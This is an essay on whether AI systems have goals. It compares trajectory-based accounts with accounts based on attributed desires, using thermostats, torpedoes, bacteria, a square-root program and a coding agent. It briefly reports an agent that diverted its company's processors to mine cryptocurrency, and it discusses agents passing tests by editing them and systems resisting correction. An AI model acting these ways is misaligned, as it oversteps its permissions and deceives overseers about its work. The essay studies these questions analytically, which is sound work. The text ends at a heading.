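# When does an AI system have a goal? Accounts based on trajectories and accounts based on attributed desires

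## What does it mean to say that an AI system is directed at a goal?

A system is goal-directed when its behaviour is organised towards some outcome. People ascribe goal-directedness to migrating birds, students on their way to a lecture, guided weapons and, increasingly, AI systems. Philosophers and scientists have disagreed since at least the 1940s about what it consists in. AI safety researchers now face the same question, because many of their forecasts depend on whether a system has a goal. For example, the forecast that a system will resist correction usually rests on the premise that it has a goal which correction would frustrate. Some accounts of goal-directedness are based on the paths a system takes, and others on the beliefs and desires that explain what it does.

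### Language models and agents

Most of the AI systems in this debate are language models. A language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In an example from Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), the text is "The cat sat on the", and the model assigns some probability to "mat" and some to "banana". A program then picks a likely token, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. Repeating this produces sentences and whole documents.

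The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science of general-purpose AI, describes two main stages in training such a model. In pre-training, the model receives an enormous amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside it to improve its predictions. The resulting model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. In post-training, developers refine it, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. The reward may follow people's preferences between answers, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs correctly. Pre-training scores only how well the model predicts the next word, but post-training can reward results. A model rewarded when its code passes a check earns the same reward however it gets the code to pass.

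On its own, a language model only produces text. A language-model agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a file system, by software called scaffolding, which carries out the model's instructions and returns the results as text. In a simple agent, the scaffolding keeps prompting the model until the task is done. *Goals Without Authors*, an essay from LawZero, a research organisation that works on safer designs for AI, calls this explicit agency because engineers deliberately build in the drive to finish the task and can see it in the design.

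A few terms recur. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that gives a system's action in each situation. For an agent, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next command. A trajectory is the series of states that a system passes through. These states can be something other than places. In *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, Lee and McShea (2020) note that a heating system moves a house through a space of temperatures. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to show how strongly a system prefers each, such as 1 if every test passes and 0 if any fails. Belief and desire have roughly their everyday meanings. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of what things are like, and desires as representations of a state to be achieved, or as rankings of such states.

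### Four cases

Much of the dispute comes out in four examples, three of them far older than language models.

A thermostat turns the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature and off when the room rises above it. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer and, unless the night is very cold, the room returns to the set temperature.

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow argued that all goal-directed behaviour works by negative feedback. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes their idea as a system sensing the gap between its current state and a target state, and acting to reduce it. A homing torpedo does this by steering towards the sound of a ship, whether a crew launches it from the south or the west. In Lee and McShea's version of the example, a pod of whales draws the torpedo off course, and it turns back towards the ship once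 their noise has gone.

A ball released anywhere on the side of a bowl rolls to the bottom, and it rolls back if flicked. Hardly anyone would say the ball has a goal. Yet its path has the same outward features as the torpedo's, so an account of goal-directedness must either distinguish the two or count the ball as goal-directed.

The fourth case is a coding agent. A user asks the agent to repair a fault in a program. The agent reads the files, drafts a plan, changes some code and runs the tests, which are short programs that check whether the code works as it should. Two of them fail. The agent reads the error messages, tries another change and runs the tests again, repeating this until they all pass. Programmers who watch this will naturally say that the agent thinks the fault is in one file and wants the tests to pass, whereas people talk about the ball that way only as a joke.

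### Three questions that people run together

Someone who asks whether an AI system has goals may be asking whether it is goal-directed at all or merely has effects. Lee and McShea argue that goal-directedness comes in degrees, and that the same organism may be more directed at its food in some conditions than in others. The question may therefore not have a simple yes or no answer for an AI system either.

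The question can also be which goal the system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that winning a tennis match and winning it by a certain margin are different goals, though a single match may fit both. They raise the same doubt about a mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese. Its goal could be that piece, any cheese, or only an end to hunger. The doubt matters in practice for the coding agent, because "make the tests pass" and "make the program work" call for the same actions most of the time, but call for different actions once the agent can edit the tests.

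The speaker may instead want to know whether the goal is the system's own. The torpedo heads for the ship because engineers designed it to and a crew fired it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) contrasts an oak, which grows and reproduces by its own nature, with a bed, which gets its function from the people who make and use it. On that view, the ends of AI systems, such as maximising a reward or serving a user, also come from outside. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise observe that a coding agent takes its objective from the user's prompt. LawZero is concerned instead with goals that emerge in training without anyone designing them, but it is not obvious that a goal becomes the system's own simply because no one intended it.

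The answers can vary independently. The torpedo is directed at something, and people can readily agree on what, but few would call the goal its own. It seems easy to grant that the coding agent's behavior is directed at something, but much harder to say what.

These questions are separate from the question of consciousness, which is whether it feels like anything to be the system. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, applies the word "want" to them in what it calls "a purely behaviorist sense" and does not claim that an AI feels anything when its goal is thwarted. Goldstein and Levinstein treat consciousness as a possible further requirement for an AI to be something that can be harmed. Some philosophers hold that all mental representation depends on experience, so for them, whether an AI has desires would depend partly on whether it is conscious. Neither family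 of accounts starts from that premise.

### Two families of account

On a trajectory-based account, a system is goal-directed if its paths show a certain pattern. It reaches the same outcome from many different starting points, which philosophers of biology call plasticity, and it returns to course after a disturbance, which they call persistence. The definition doesn't require a mind, so it can apply to a bacterium as well as a person, and an observer can check it by measurement. Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite developed versions of the idea in the early 1950s. Others in the same tradition, including Ernest Nagel, added a condition on the mechanism that produces the paths. Nagel's condition excludes a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

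On an attributed-desire account, a system is goal-directed when it is correct to attribute beliefs and desires to it. A student walks to a certain building because she wants to hear a lecture and believes it is there. If she had believed it was somewhere else, she would have gone there instead, with the same desire. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker, whom Goldstein and Levinstein quote, defined belief and desire together by saying that someone who desires an outcome is inclined towards actions that would generally produce it if their beliefs were correct. By this definition, a person can desire the philosopher's stone and spend a lifetime searching for it, even though no actions could lead to it.

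Defenders of accounts based on attributed desires disagree about what makes an attribution correct. Interpretationists, most famously Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, hold that having desires is simply being a system that people can explain well as a rational agent with those desires. Dennett calls predicting a system in this way the intentional stance. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the view to a language-model agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent's behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party, and for an interpretationist that is the kind of fact that makes it correct to say the agent wants to plan one.

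Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, also require a desire to be an inner state that carries its content (that there be a party, say) and drives action. The right sort of behaviour is evidence for such a state, but two systems could behave alike when only one of them has it. In *Representation and Agency*, Shea (2026) draws a similar distinction, keeping "goal-directedness" for systems with real inner representations and calling the purely behavioural pattern "outcome-directedness". He adds that the behavioural view already builds in some unity of purpose, since only fairly coherent behaviour supports an attribution. A system could have many inner representations of goals and still undo with one action what it had achieved with another, so Shea thinks a realist account of agency must include coherence as a separate requirement.

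*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) puts off the choice. It counts an AI system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions as if it had beliefs and goals, and makes no stronger claim about the system's mind. An interpretationist would reply that if the system acts this way in a wide enough range of situations, there is nothing more to find out about whether it really has beliefs and goals.

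How an investigator would study the coding agent depends on which account she holds. With a trajectory-based account, she would start the agent on many different broken programs and interfere with it, by deleting a file halfway through or undoing its last change, to see whether it still got the tests to pass. She would also let it alter the tests, to learn which outcome the paths converge on.

An interpretationist would ask whether beliefs about the code, a desire to satisfy the user and a current plan explain what a coding agent does across a wide range of situations. Goldstein and Levinstein find that description natural, especially because coding agents often write out a plan and then follow it. But they leave the question open, because a small change in the wording of a prompt can change a model's behaviour considerably, and desires that shift with the wording do not explain much.

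If she were a representationalist, she would look inside the network for a state that represents the tests passing, then alter that state to see whether the agent stopped working towards passing them. Goldstein and Levinstein think this approach is more promising in the long run because researchers have complete access to a language model's internals, which they never have with a person.

### Why builders and regulators care

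Developers choose a language model's training objective, but they do not directly set the goal of the trained system. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training objectives often capture only part of what developers intend. Developers then have to discover what the trained system is directed at, if anything. Rajcic and Søgaard call the detection of such unnoticed goals a key aim of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, although they conclude that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* warns that systems can become hard to predict, intervene on and govern when they pursue preferred states across many contexts.

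The choice of account can affect how people respond when an AI system misbehaves. In a preprint of December 2025, researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba reported that one of their agents had opened a connection to an outside address and diverted the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. LawZero interprets this as implicit agency, its term for goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. That may be right, but a single trajectory does not show whether the agent would have found another way to the processors if someone had blocked the first, or whether the model internally represented the resources it was gathering. If the behaviour was a stray habit, blocking one connection may be enough to stop it, but a system with a standing goal is likely to look for another route.

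Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, providers must always assess the risk of loss of control and must examine a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists "misalignment with human intent" among those propensities. A propensity is a tendency that holds across situations, so an assessor needs some view of what it takes to have one, which capability tests do not provide.

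Public bodies also have to decide how much money and staff to devote to loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible, but argues that even this is reason to monitor the components that would make them possible. Governments have set different priorities. The remit of South Korea's AI Safety Institute includes loss of control, while the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on risks such as weapons of mass destruction and cybersecurity.

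Courts also face this question when an AI agent has caused damage and they must decide who is responsible. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, with responsibility falling on the people and companies behind the system. They base their argument about intention partly on experiments in which autonomous agents persisted with a goal, and they do not claim that the machine is a person.

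## How can a goal be defined by the paths a system takes?

Gerd Sommerhoff and Richard Braithwaite wanted to identify goal-directed systems by their behaviour alone. According to Lee and McShea's history, Sommerhoff argued in 1950 that such a system has to be flexible, adjusting its behaviour in relation to its target so that it still gets there. Three years later, Braithwaite proposed plasticity as the test, meaning that the system moves towards its goal under a variety of circumstances. Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence in a theory of how a system's parts work together. When one part strays, others compensate, as when a homing torpedo's rudder turns because the sound of its target ship has shifted to one side.

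A mouse embryo is persistent because it returns to course even after a drastic disturbance. McShea and Babcock point out in *Elusive but everywhere* that if someone splits an early embryo in half, each half will grow into a complete mouse. A sea turtle shows plasticity because it can start almost anywhere in an area hundreds of miles across and find the Florida beach where it hatched.

Observing a single path isn't enough to establish either property. A turtle that reaches the beach once may have drifted there on a current, so an observer needs to see many journeys or interfere with one. Lee and McShea suggest that even a person solving a problem follows a path through a series of mental states towards a solution, although they admit it isn't obvious how to define a space of such states.

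### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea set aside the search for a definition and asked how persistent and how plastic a given system is. Their starting point is an entity that moves in steps along a line, with its goal at zero. Even if it moves at random, about half its steps will bring it closer, and those shouldn't count in its favour. They therefore measure persistence as bias towards the goal beyond what chance would produce:

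P = (G/N − R) / (1 − R)

Here N is the number of moves, G is the number of those moves that bring the entity closer to the goal, and R is the proportion of moves that would bring a randomly moving entity closer in the same place. An entity that always moves closer scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

R depends on the surroundings. On an open line it is 0.5. A bacterium at the edge of a dish can move in few directions except inwards, so R is higher there, and some of its progress towards food in the middle is not evidence of a goal. If every available move from the corner of a grid leads towards the goal, R is 1 and persistence is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. Lee and McShea therefore split the space into zones and calculate persistence separately for each.

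For plasticity, earlier writers had asked whether a system can reach its goal from a variety of starting points. That test is too easy on a line or a flat surface, where even a random walk gets to any given point eventually. Lee and McShea ask instead how much longer the path becomes as the starting point moves farther away. They plot path length against starting distance, fit a straight line and take its slope, S:

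Q = 1/S

A system that always goes straight to its goal has a slope of 1 and a plasticity of 1. If each extra metre of starting distance adds four metres to the path, plasticity is 0.25.

Lee and McShea tried both measures on recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, where the concentration of a chemical attractant rose steadily along its length. *E. coli* alternates between swimming straight and tumbling into a random new direction, and its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. They compared each bacterium's position every half second. In one stretch of the channel, 14,329 of 27,560 moves (52%) went up the gradient, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so persistence was 0.04. Most of the channel gave similar figures. Plasticity was 0.714 for bacteria heading for one line across the channel and 0.502 for a second line, where the attractant was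 stronger.

The other subject was a person searching with one fingertip for a source of heat under a metal plate. The plate was marked with a grid of points about 2.5 centimetres apart. The subject started from the centre and moved along the grid lines, and the experimenters moved the source after each of the 40 runs. On average, the subject began to feel the heat about four grid units away. Between three and four units from the source, 85 of 120 moves (71%) brought the fingertip closer, compared with about 44% expected by chance, so persistence was 0.48. Farther out, persistence was lower but mostly still above zero, probably because the subject could see the edges of the plate and steered away from them. Plasticity was only 0.176.

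Lee and McShea warn against concluding that bacteria are more plastic than people, since the two experiments had little in common. They conclude that goal-directedness comes in degrees, though they don't offer a score above which a system counts as goal-directed. They also conclude that it has at least two partly independent components.

The figures support the first conclusion well, because the same person searching for the same kind of source was much more persistent near it than far away. The best argument given for the second is a thought experiment about two people with the same goal. One keeps it constantly in mind but zigzags, so that almost every step brings him only slightly closer, which makes him persistent but not plastic. The other mostly wanders but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal, so she is plastic but not persistent.

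The bacteria are weaker evidence for independence. For an entity that takes equal steps along an open line, the average path length is the starting distance divided by P. The two measures then agree, so a persistence of 0.04 should go with a plasticity of about 0.04, not 0.7. Part of the gap probably comes from the choice of tracks. Lee and McShea could measure plasticity only in bacteria that reached the line while the camera was following them, and these tend to be the ones that took short, direct paths. This selection seems likely to have biased the slope, because a bacterium that starts farther away has more chances to wander out of the sample. Lee and McShea acknowledge the selection but doubt that it had this effect.

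### Guidance from outside

A persistence score does not explain how a system gets back on course. Daniel McShea's explanation, developed with Gunnar Babcock and called field theory, is that something larger surrounds the system and directs it. For the turtle this is the Earth's magnetic field, and for the torpedo it is the sound spreading out from the ship. *An externalist teleology* (Babcock and McShea 2021) uses "field" for any physical structure larger than the things it contains, so even the wall of a balloon is a field for the gas inside. *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept* (Babcock and McShea 2023) extends the idea to caribou, which migrate away from dense swarms of mosquitoes. The swarm as a whole is larger than the herd and thins out in some directions.

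Babcock and McShea distinguish guidance from mechanism. The torpedo's electronics turn its rudder, but the information about where the ship is comes from the sound, not the electronics. The sound is present throughout the surrounding water, so wherever a current carries the torpedo, it can still detect the sound. This makes the torpedo both persistent and plastic.

Their favourite evidence comes from dung beetles, which roll their dung away from the pile in a straight line before a rival can steal it. The beetles steer by light from the sky, and they lost their way when researchers fitted them with small shields that blocked the view overhead. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) also argue on engineering grounds that a beetle with the whole sequence of its footsteps stored in its brain would go permanently off course the first time it stumbled, whereas a beetle that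 steers by the sky can stumble repeatedly and still get back on course.

The shields show that the beetle needs information from outside, but not that its guidance comes only from there, since a beetle with a damaged brain would presumably get lost too. Babcock and McShea agree that the internal mechanisms are indispensable, so the disagreement is partly about which contribution should be called direction. They present field theory as a regularity rather than a definition, and would accept in principle that some goal-directed system might work another way.

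The theory leads Babcock and McShea to the odd conclusion that the bacterium has more agency outside a food gradient than inside it. By agency they mean the control that an organism's own internal structures have over it. Inside the gradient, the concentration also guides the bacterium towards the food. Outside the gradient, it runs and tumbles as before, but nothing external guides it, so its path has no overall direction and it eventually starves. A bacterium that enters the gradient therefore becomes more goal-directed and less of an agent, although nothing inside it needs to have changed. If that is right, a test of goal-directedness always tests a system in particular surroundings, and the result may not hold in others.

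Field theory fits a self-driving car less well. McShea and Babcock describe the car as moving within a microwave field from mobile-phone masts, which directs it back towards its destination after a detour. *Field goals*, a conference abstract on the same theory, gives that role to the signals from GPS satellites. Yet thousands of cars in a city receive the same signals and drive to different places. A car can work out its location from the signals, but its destination depends on the address that a passenger typed in.

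Babcock and McShea also count intentions as fields. On their account, a carpenter's intentions are the field that directs a hammer, so they could reply that the passenger's intention directs the car in the same way. But the car will continue to the address in its memory even after the passenger has fallen asleep or changed her mind, so the address seems to be part of the mechanism. Field theory explains well how the car corrects its course, but it is less good at explaining why the car is going to the airport.

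### Target sets and basins of attraction

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, came to the subject from computer science. He wanted to know what a program that searches for the best answer to a problem has in common with a team of people building a house. He treats everything involved, including the builders, their materials and their food, as a single system and asks how its arrangement changes over time, without separating the part that guides from the part it guides.

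An optimizing system, in Flint's sense, tends to move from any configuration in a large set, called the basin of attraction, into a much smaller target set, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. The building site is an optimizing system because if someone takes down a few walls at night, the builders will put them up again the next day, and the site will still end up containing a house that matches the plans.

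Many orderly systems do not meet the definition. A satellite knocked into a new orbit stays there. Moving one ball on a billiard table mid-game changes where all of them come to rest. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but the water only remains in a set of configurations it already occupied, and a drop that gets out has no tendency to go back in. But a ball rolling into a valley does meet the definition. Flint accepts this, and so does *Defining optimization*, which treats such cases as real but uninteresting.

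Flint describes optimizing systems along three dimensions. One is robustness, which is how many kinds of disturbance a system can withstand and how large they can be. A self-driving car can recover if someone moves it to another street, but perhaps not if someone alters the wrong piece of its computer's memory.

Duality is how cleanly the system divides into a part that optimizes and a part that it changes. When a robot moves a vase, the system divides cleanly into the robot and the vase. A tree grows towards its full size, and can sprout a new trunk if someone cuts it down, but it doesn't divide cleanly because no one part of it does this to the rest.

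A system is retargetable if a microscopic change would give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, but no comparably small change will make a ball roll to a different valley. Retargetability also deals with the difficulty about the car, because the address is a small internal detail, and changing it changes where the whole system ends up.

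Flint regards goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems, and counts the tree only as an optimizing system. But if goal-directedness just means that behaviour is organised towards some outcome, the tree is goal-directed too, and Flint's definition of an optimizing system can serve as an account of goal-directedness.

Readers soon raised awkward cases in the essay's comments. John Wentworth described a program that solves a problem in one go with algebra. The program seems to optimize, but it has no intermediate guesses to disturb. Richard Ngo imagined someone who wants to travel as fast as possible and so has no set of target states, because there is always a higher speed. Rohin Shah suggested replacing the target set with a utility function and checking whether its value robustly tends to rise. Flint worried that for any system, however aimless, someone could invent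 a ranking of states that it appears to climb. Allowing only simple rankings might help, but he thought it risky to rely on that.

### The square root of two

Flint's first example is a short program that calculates the square root of two. It keeps an estimate, x, and repeatedly moves it downhill on the curve (x² − 2)², which is at its lowest when x² equals 2. The slope of the curve at x is 4x(x² − 2). With a step size of 0.001, each step is:

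new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The program stops when the slope is almost zero. If it starts at 1, the slope is −4 and the next estimate is 1.004. About 1,300 steps later it stops at 1.41421356.

Suppose that someone overwrites the estimate with 3 while the program is running. In most software, changing a variable like this would cause a crash or a wrong answer. Here the slope at 3 is 84, so the next estimate is 2.916 and the one after that is 2.840. After about 400 steps, the estimate is back within a thousandth of 1.414. If someone overwrites the estimate after the program has stopped, however, it will stay wrong.

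Flint writes that the first estimate can be "any number whatsoever", but a few other starting values show that this is too strong for this code.

| Starting estimate | Next two estimates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.916, 2.840 | settles at 1.414 |
| −1 | −1.004, −1.008 | settles at −1.414 |
| 0 | none | stops at once, with the answer 0 |
| 16 | −0.256, −0.258 | settles at −1.414 |
| 20 | −11.840, −5.296 | settles at −1.414 |
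| 22 | −20.416, 13.459 | settles at 1.414 |
| 23 | −25.484, 40.513 | grows until the program crashes |

The edge of the basin is at the square root of 502, or about 22.4. Beyond it, each step overshoots so far that the estimate lands farther from zero than before, and the next overshoot is larger. Reducing the step size to 0.0001 would move the edge out to about 70.7, but the program would need about ten times as many steps. At exactly zero the slope is also zero, so the program stops there, just as it would at a correct answer.

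Almost every starting value between −22.4 and 22.4 leads the program to one of the two square roots of 2, 1.414 or −1.414. These paths fit two descriptions of its target equally well. The target could be the set of both roots, with a basin that includes almost all of that range. It could also be the positive root alone, with a smaller and more irregular basin that contains 22 but not 20.

Basins can have much stranger shapes in systems with more dimensions. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Yuanzhao Zhang and Steven Strogatz argue that when such a system has several attractors, its basins should look something like an octopus, with long tentacles in many directions. Testing such a system from a few dozen starting points may reveal very little about where a basin ends.

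The program is also easy to retarget. Its code computes the curve in one line and the slope in another. Changing the 2 to a 3 in the slope line sends the estimate to 1.732, the square root of three. The same change in the curve line doesn't affect where the estimate goes, because the program never uses that line's result. Flint named the variable in the curve line "objective", so a reader looking for the program's goal would naturally turn to that line first, a mistake that an observer who only watched the paths would not make.

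By Lee and McShea's measures, the program scores higher than either of their living subjects. From any starting value above 0 and up to 15, every step brings the estimate closer to 1.414 without doubling back, so persistence and plasticity are both 1. This fits their warning about comparing scores from different settings. It also suggests that what makes a person's goals more impressive than a ten-line program's has to do with the range of obstacles and surroundings the person can handle, which is closer to Flint's robustness.

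### Disturbing an AI system

Babcock and McShea state that goal-directedness does not require intentions, and Flint sets aside the question of whether optimization does. Two researchers who disagree about whether language models have beliefs could therefore run the same test on a model and agree about the result.

Lee and McShea suggest using their measures to compare successive generations of floor-sweeping robots. Software is in some ways a better subject than a living organism. Lee and McShea had to assume that all their bacteria responded to the attractant in about the same way, but a researcher can restart an AI agent from an identical state repeatedly, changing one thing each time. Researchers have already tested a language model this way in simple grid worlds.

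For the coding agent, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as a move towards the goal. The number of failing tests is an obvious measure of distance. Random edits to a program hardly ever repair anything, so R would be close to zero, and persistence would be roughly the share of edits after which fewer tests fail. But a good programmer sometimes breaks ten tests on the way to a proper repair, and this measure would treat that edit as a move away from the goal. A measure based only on where the agent finished would avoid the problem, but it would leave out how the agent got there.

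The second difficulty is that Lee and McShea's formulas measure distance from a goal, so an investigator has to specify the goal before using them. If she doesn't know what the agent is directed at, she would have to calculate its scores for several candidate goals. On ordinary tasks, passing the tests and producing a working program would probably both score well. To separate them, she could add an incorrect test that the agent can pass only by breaking the program. If the agent keeps returning to a program that passes every test but doesn't work, even after she undoes its changes, its paths are converging on passing the tests.

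## Does a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl have a goal?

The ball has a goal if we judge by its path alone, because it passes the tests of plasticity and persistence. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) gives a thrown ball as an example of something that fails them, since it doesn't return to its course after a gust of wind. But many things pass. A pendulum comes to rest at its lowest point. A gas released in one corner of a box spreads evenly through it, and spreads again if a piston squeezes it back into the corner and then withdraws.

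In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau calls this the equilibrium problem. He quotes Ernest Nagel's admission that almost any process that restores an equilibrium is persistent and plastic. Nagel thought a concept covering all of them would be superfluous. Bedau also worries about faulty systems. Suppose a thermostat's sensor reads five degrees too low, so that it holds a room at 25 degrees when the dial is at 20. On a trajectory-based account, the thermostat's goal is 25 degrees.

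### Feedback, compensation and programs

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) offers two ways to deny that the ball has a goal. One is that only active behaviour can be purposeful, where behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. The ball gets its energy from whoever lifted it up the side, so its behaviour is passive. But the paper's examples of passive behaviour include the soaring flight of a bird, and a vulture circling on rising air in search of a carcass surely has a goal.

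The other is the requirement of negative feedback, which the homing torpedo meets. Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) treats it as clear that a ball in a bowl has no such feedback. The mathematics makes this less clear. If a small ball of weight W is a short distance x from the bottom of a round bowl of radius r, the force pushing it back is about:

F = −(W/r)x

A heater whose output is proportional to the gap between the room's temperature and the set temperature follows a rule of the same form. The heating system has a sensor whose signal controls a separate supply of power, whereas gravity acts on the ball directly. That is a good reason to treat the two differently, but it depends on their internal structure, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had set out not to consider when classifying behaviour.

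Feedback may also be too strict a requirement. Rosenblueth and colleagues mention a snake that strikes at a frog too quickly for any signal from its eyes to correct the strike, but they still classify the strike as purposeful.

Nagel added that the parts which compensate for one another must be able, in principle, to vary independently. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce its supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed, so the compensation depends on how the parts are connected. With the ball, the laws of motion alone determine how hard gravity pushes it back from any position. Bedau tried several ways to make Nagel's condition precise and found a difficulty with each.

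| Proposed condition | Bedau's difficulty |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band that stretches with the temperature meets it |
| At least two independent forces restore the goal state | A steel pendulum above a magnet meets it |
| The restoring forces are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles that keep blood at about 90% water fail it, because each responds only to the blood |
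| Disturbing and restoring forces are independent | Working goal-directed systems fail it, because their restoring forces match the disturbances |
| They are independent except where the system's own structure links them | A ball in a bowl meets it, because slicing off the bowl's sides breaks the link |
| The link between them is complex and indirect | A sufficiently elaborate pendulum meets it |

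The sliced bowl is the strongest counterexample to Nagel's condition, because it shows that a bowl is a structure too. But none of Bedau's pendulums has a part that senses how far the bob is from its resting position and adjusts a supply of power accordingly. His examples therefore refute Nagel's condition but not a feedback condition that requires a sensor.

Bedau himself thinks the ball has no goal because its behaviour does nobody any good. He imagines an animal with a ball and bowl inside it as an organ of balance. The ball moves just as before, but it now helps the animal and is part of a goal-directed system. The difficulty is that some goals benefit no one. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, repeats a case from Rosenblueth and Wiener of a weapon that, contrary to its designer's intentions, is organised to kill innocent people. Such a weapon might be useless to everyone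 and would still be directed at its victims. Anyone worried about the goals of AI systems needs an account that covers cases like this.

As Okasha (2022) explains in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the biologist Ernst Mayr defined a goal-directed process as one guided by an evolved internal program that encodes its end point. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is programmed too, though it isn't directed at a goal. He also objected that people work out a salmon's goal by watching the salmon, since they can't see its program. Okasha rejects the second objection because how people discover a goal is separate from what makes it the goal. He himself doubts that genes form a program at all, because they constantly respond to their surroundings.

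Unlike a ball, a computer runs a program, but the program may not specify a goal. The short program that finds the square root of two contains an instruction that fixes its target. The code that runs a language model is much the same whatever the model has learned, and nobody wrote a line in it stating the model's goal. An investigator would have to find something among the trained connections that fixes the model's target as that instruction does.

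### Accepting the ball as a weak case

Flint and the field theorists accept the ball as a weak case of having a goal. *Teleology* also takes this reply seriously, since the ball finds its way back only within the bowl. Even there, a ruler laid across the side would stop it. Flint imagines adding a robot whose job is to get a ball to the bottom of a valley, and the robot would lift the ball over a barrier. The target is the same with and without the robot, but the robot can deal with many more kinds of disturbance.

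This seems to answer Nagel's fear that the concept would become superfluous. Everything has a temperature, and temperature is still a useful concept because it comes in degrees. In a passage quoted in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, Nagel recalled that people had once thought falling bodies and rising smoke were goal-directed, and he left open whether the current distinction between what is goal-directed and what isn't always has an objective basis.

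Bedau's worry about faulty systems also has a reasonable answer. The thermostat with the bad sensor is now directed at 25 degrees, and the dial shows what its user wanted. But if the ball has a goal, people learn very little from the fact that a system has a goal by itself. To predict that an AI system will resist correction, they also need to know which obstacles it can get around.

The reply to the gas example is different. A target set must be small compared with its basin of attraction. If a box holds 10,000 molecules, each in either the left or the right half, then more than 99.99% of the possible arrangements have between 48% and 52% of the molecules on the left. The target that an evenly spread gas reaches therefore includes almost every possible arrangement. Flint uses the same reasoning to argue that the universe, as it drifts towards disorder, is at most an extremely weak optimizing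 system.

But the size of a target depends on how the investigator describes the states. If the investigator describes the gas only by the share of molecules on the left, which can be anything from 0% to 100%, the gas moves from a wide range into a narrow band. If the investigator describes every molecule, the ball's target is no longer small, because a ball that comes to rest gives off its energy as heat, and the molecules of a slightly warmer bowl have many more possible arrangements than those of a cooler bowl with the ball high on its side. The condition excludes the gas and keeps the ball only if the investigator describes the gas in fine detail and the ball in broad terms. The condition is useful once people agree on a description, but the states of an AI agent have no obvious description.

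### Goals that do not exist

A knight spends his life searching for the Holy Grail, but neither he nor anyone else ever reaches it, so no paths converge on it. *Teleology* gives the example of scientists searching for an element that doesn't exist, and Okasha mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up. Israel Scheffler was among the philosophers who pressed such cases in the 1950s and 1960s. Requiring feedback makes the problem worse for trajectory accounts, because a target that doesn't exist can't send signals.

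The natural reply is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. The salmon would have reached the stream if there had been water in it. In Scheffler's own example, a dog trapped in a cave paws at a door that nobody ever opens, but the dog would leave if somebody did.

Conditionals like these can be false even when the goal is real. *Teleology* gives the example of a dog that wants to go out but, when the door opens, feels the freezing air and stays in. Adding "provided its goal does not change" would handle this case, but then the definition of a goal would mention goals. The conditionals can also be true when there is no such goal. In an example of Scheffler's that Tugby recounts, a cat crouching at a mousehole would go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it isn't waiting for cream.

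These examples count against an account that relies on a single conditional. They are weaker objections to an account based on what the dog does across many cases. If the dog leaves on nearly every day that someone opens the door, one exception on a freezing day matters little. Tugby notes a similar proposal for dispositions such as fragility, based on the proportion of suitable cases in which a thing would break, but he adds that it has its own problems.

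Impossible goals are harder to account for, because there are no circumstances in which the system succeeds. Douglas Ehring's *Teleology and impossible goals* (1986) is about this kind of goal. Tugby's preferred theory treats goals as real powers that a system can have without ever exercising. This can account for ordinary failure, but he acknowledges that impossible goals may be a problem for his theory too.

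For centuries, geometers tried to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that this is impossible. A geometer attempting it stops when she thinks she has found the construction, so her paths converge on that belief. But if the belief were all she wanted, she would have no reason to start again when a colleague pointed out a mistake. To describe what she is doing, an observer has to distinguish what she believes from what she wants.

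A coding agent can be in a similar position. Suppose one test requires a function to return 1 for a certain input, and another requires it to return 2. No ordinary repair will pass both. An investigator could delete either test and see whether the agent gets all the others to pass. If it does so in many such variants, the investigator can reasonably say that it was also working towards passing all the tests in the impossible case. This is probably the best reply a defender of a trajectory-based account can give. But it assumes that the agent's goal stayed the same when the task changed, and the investigator can't confirm that from the paths alone.

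### A target for every path

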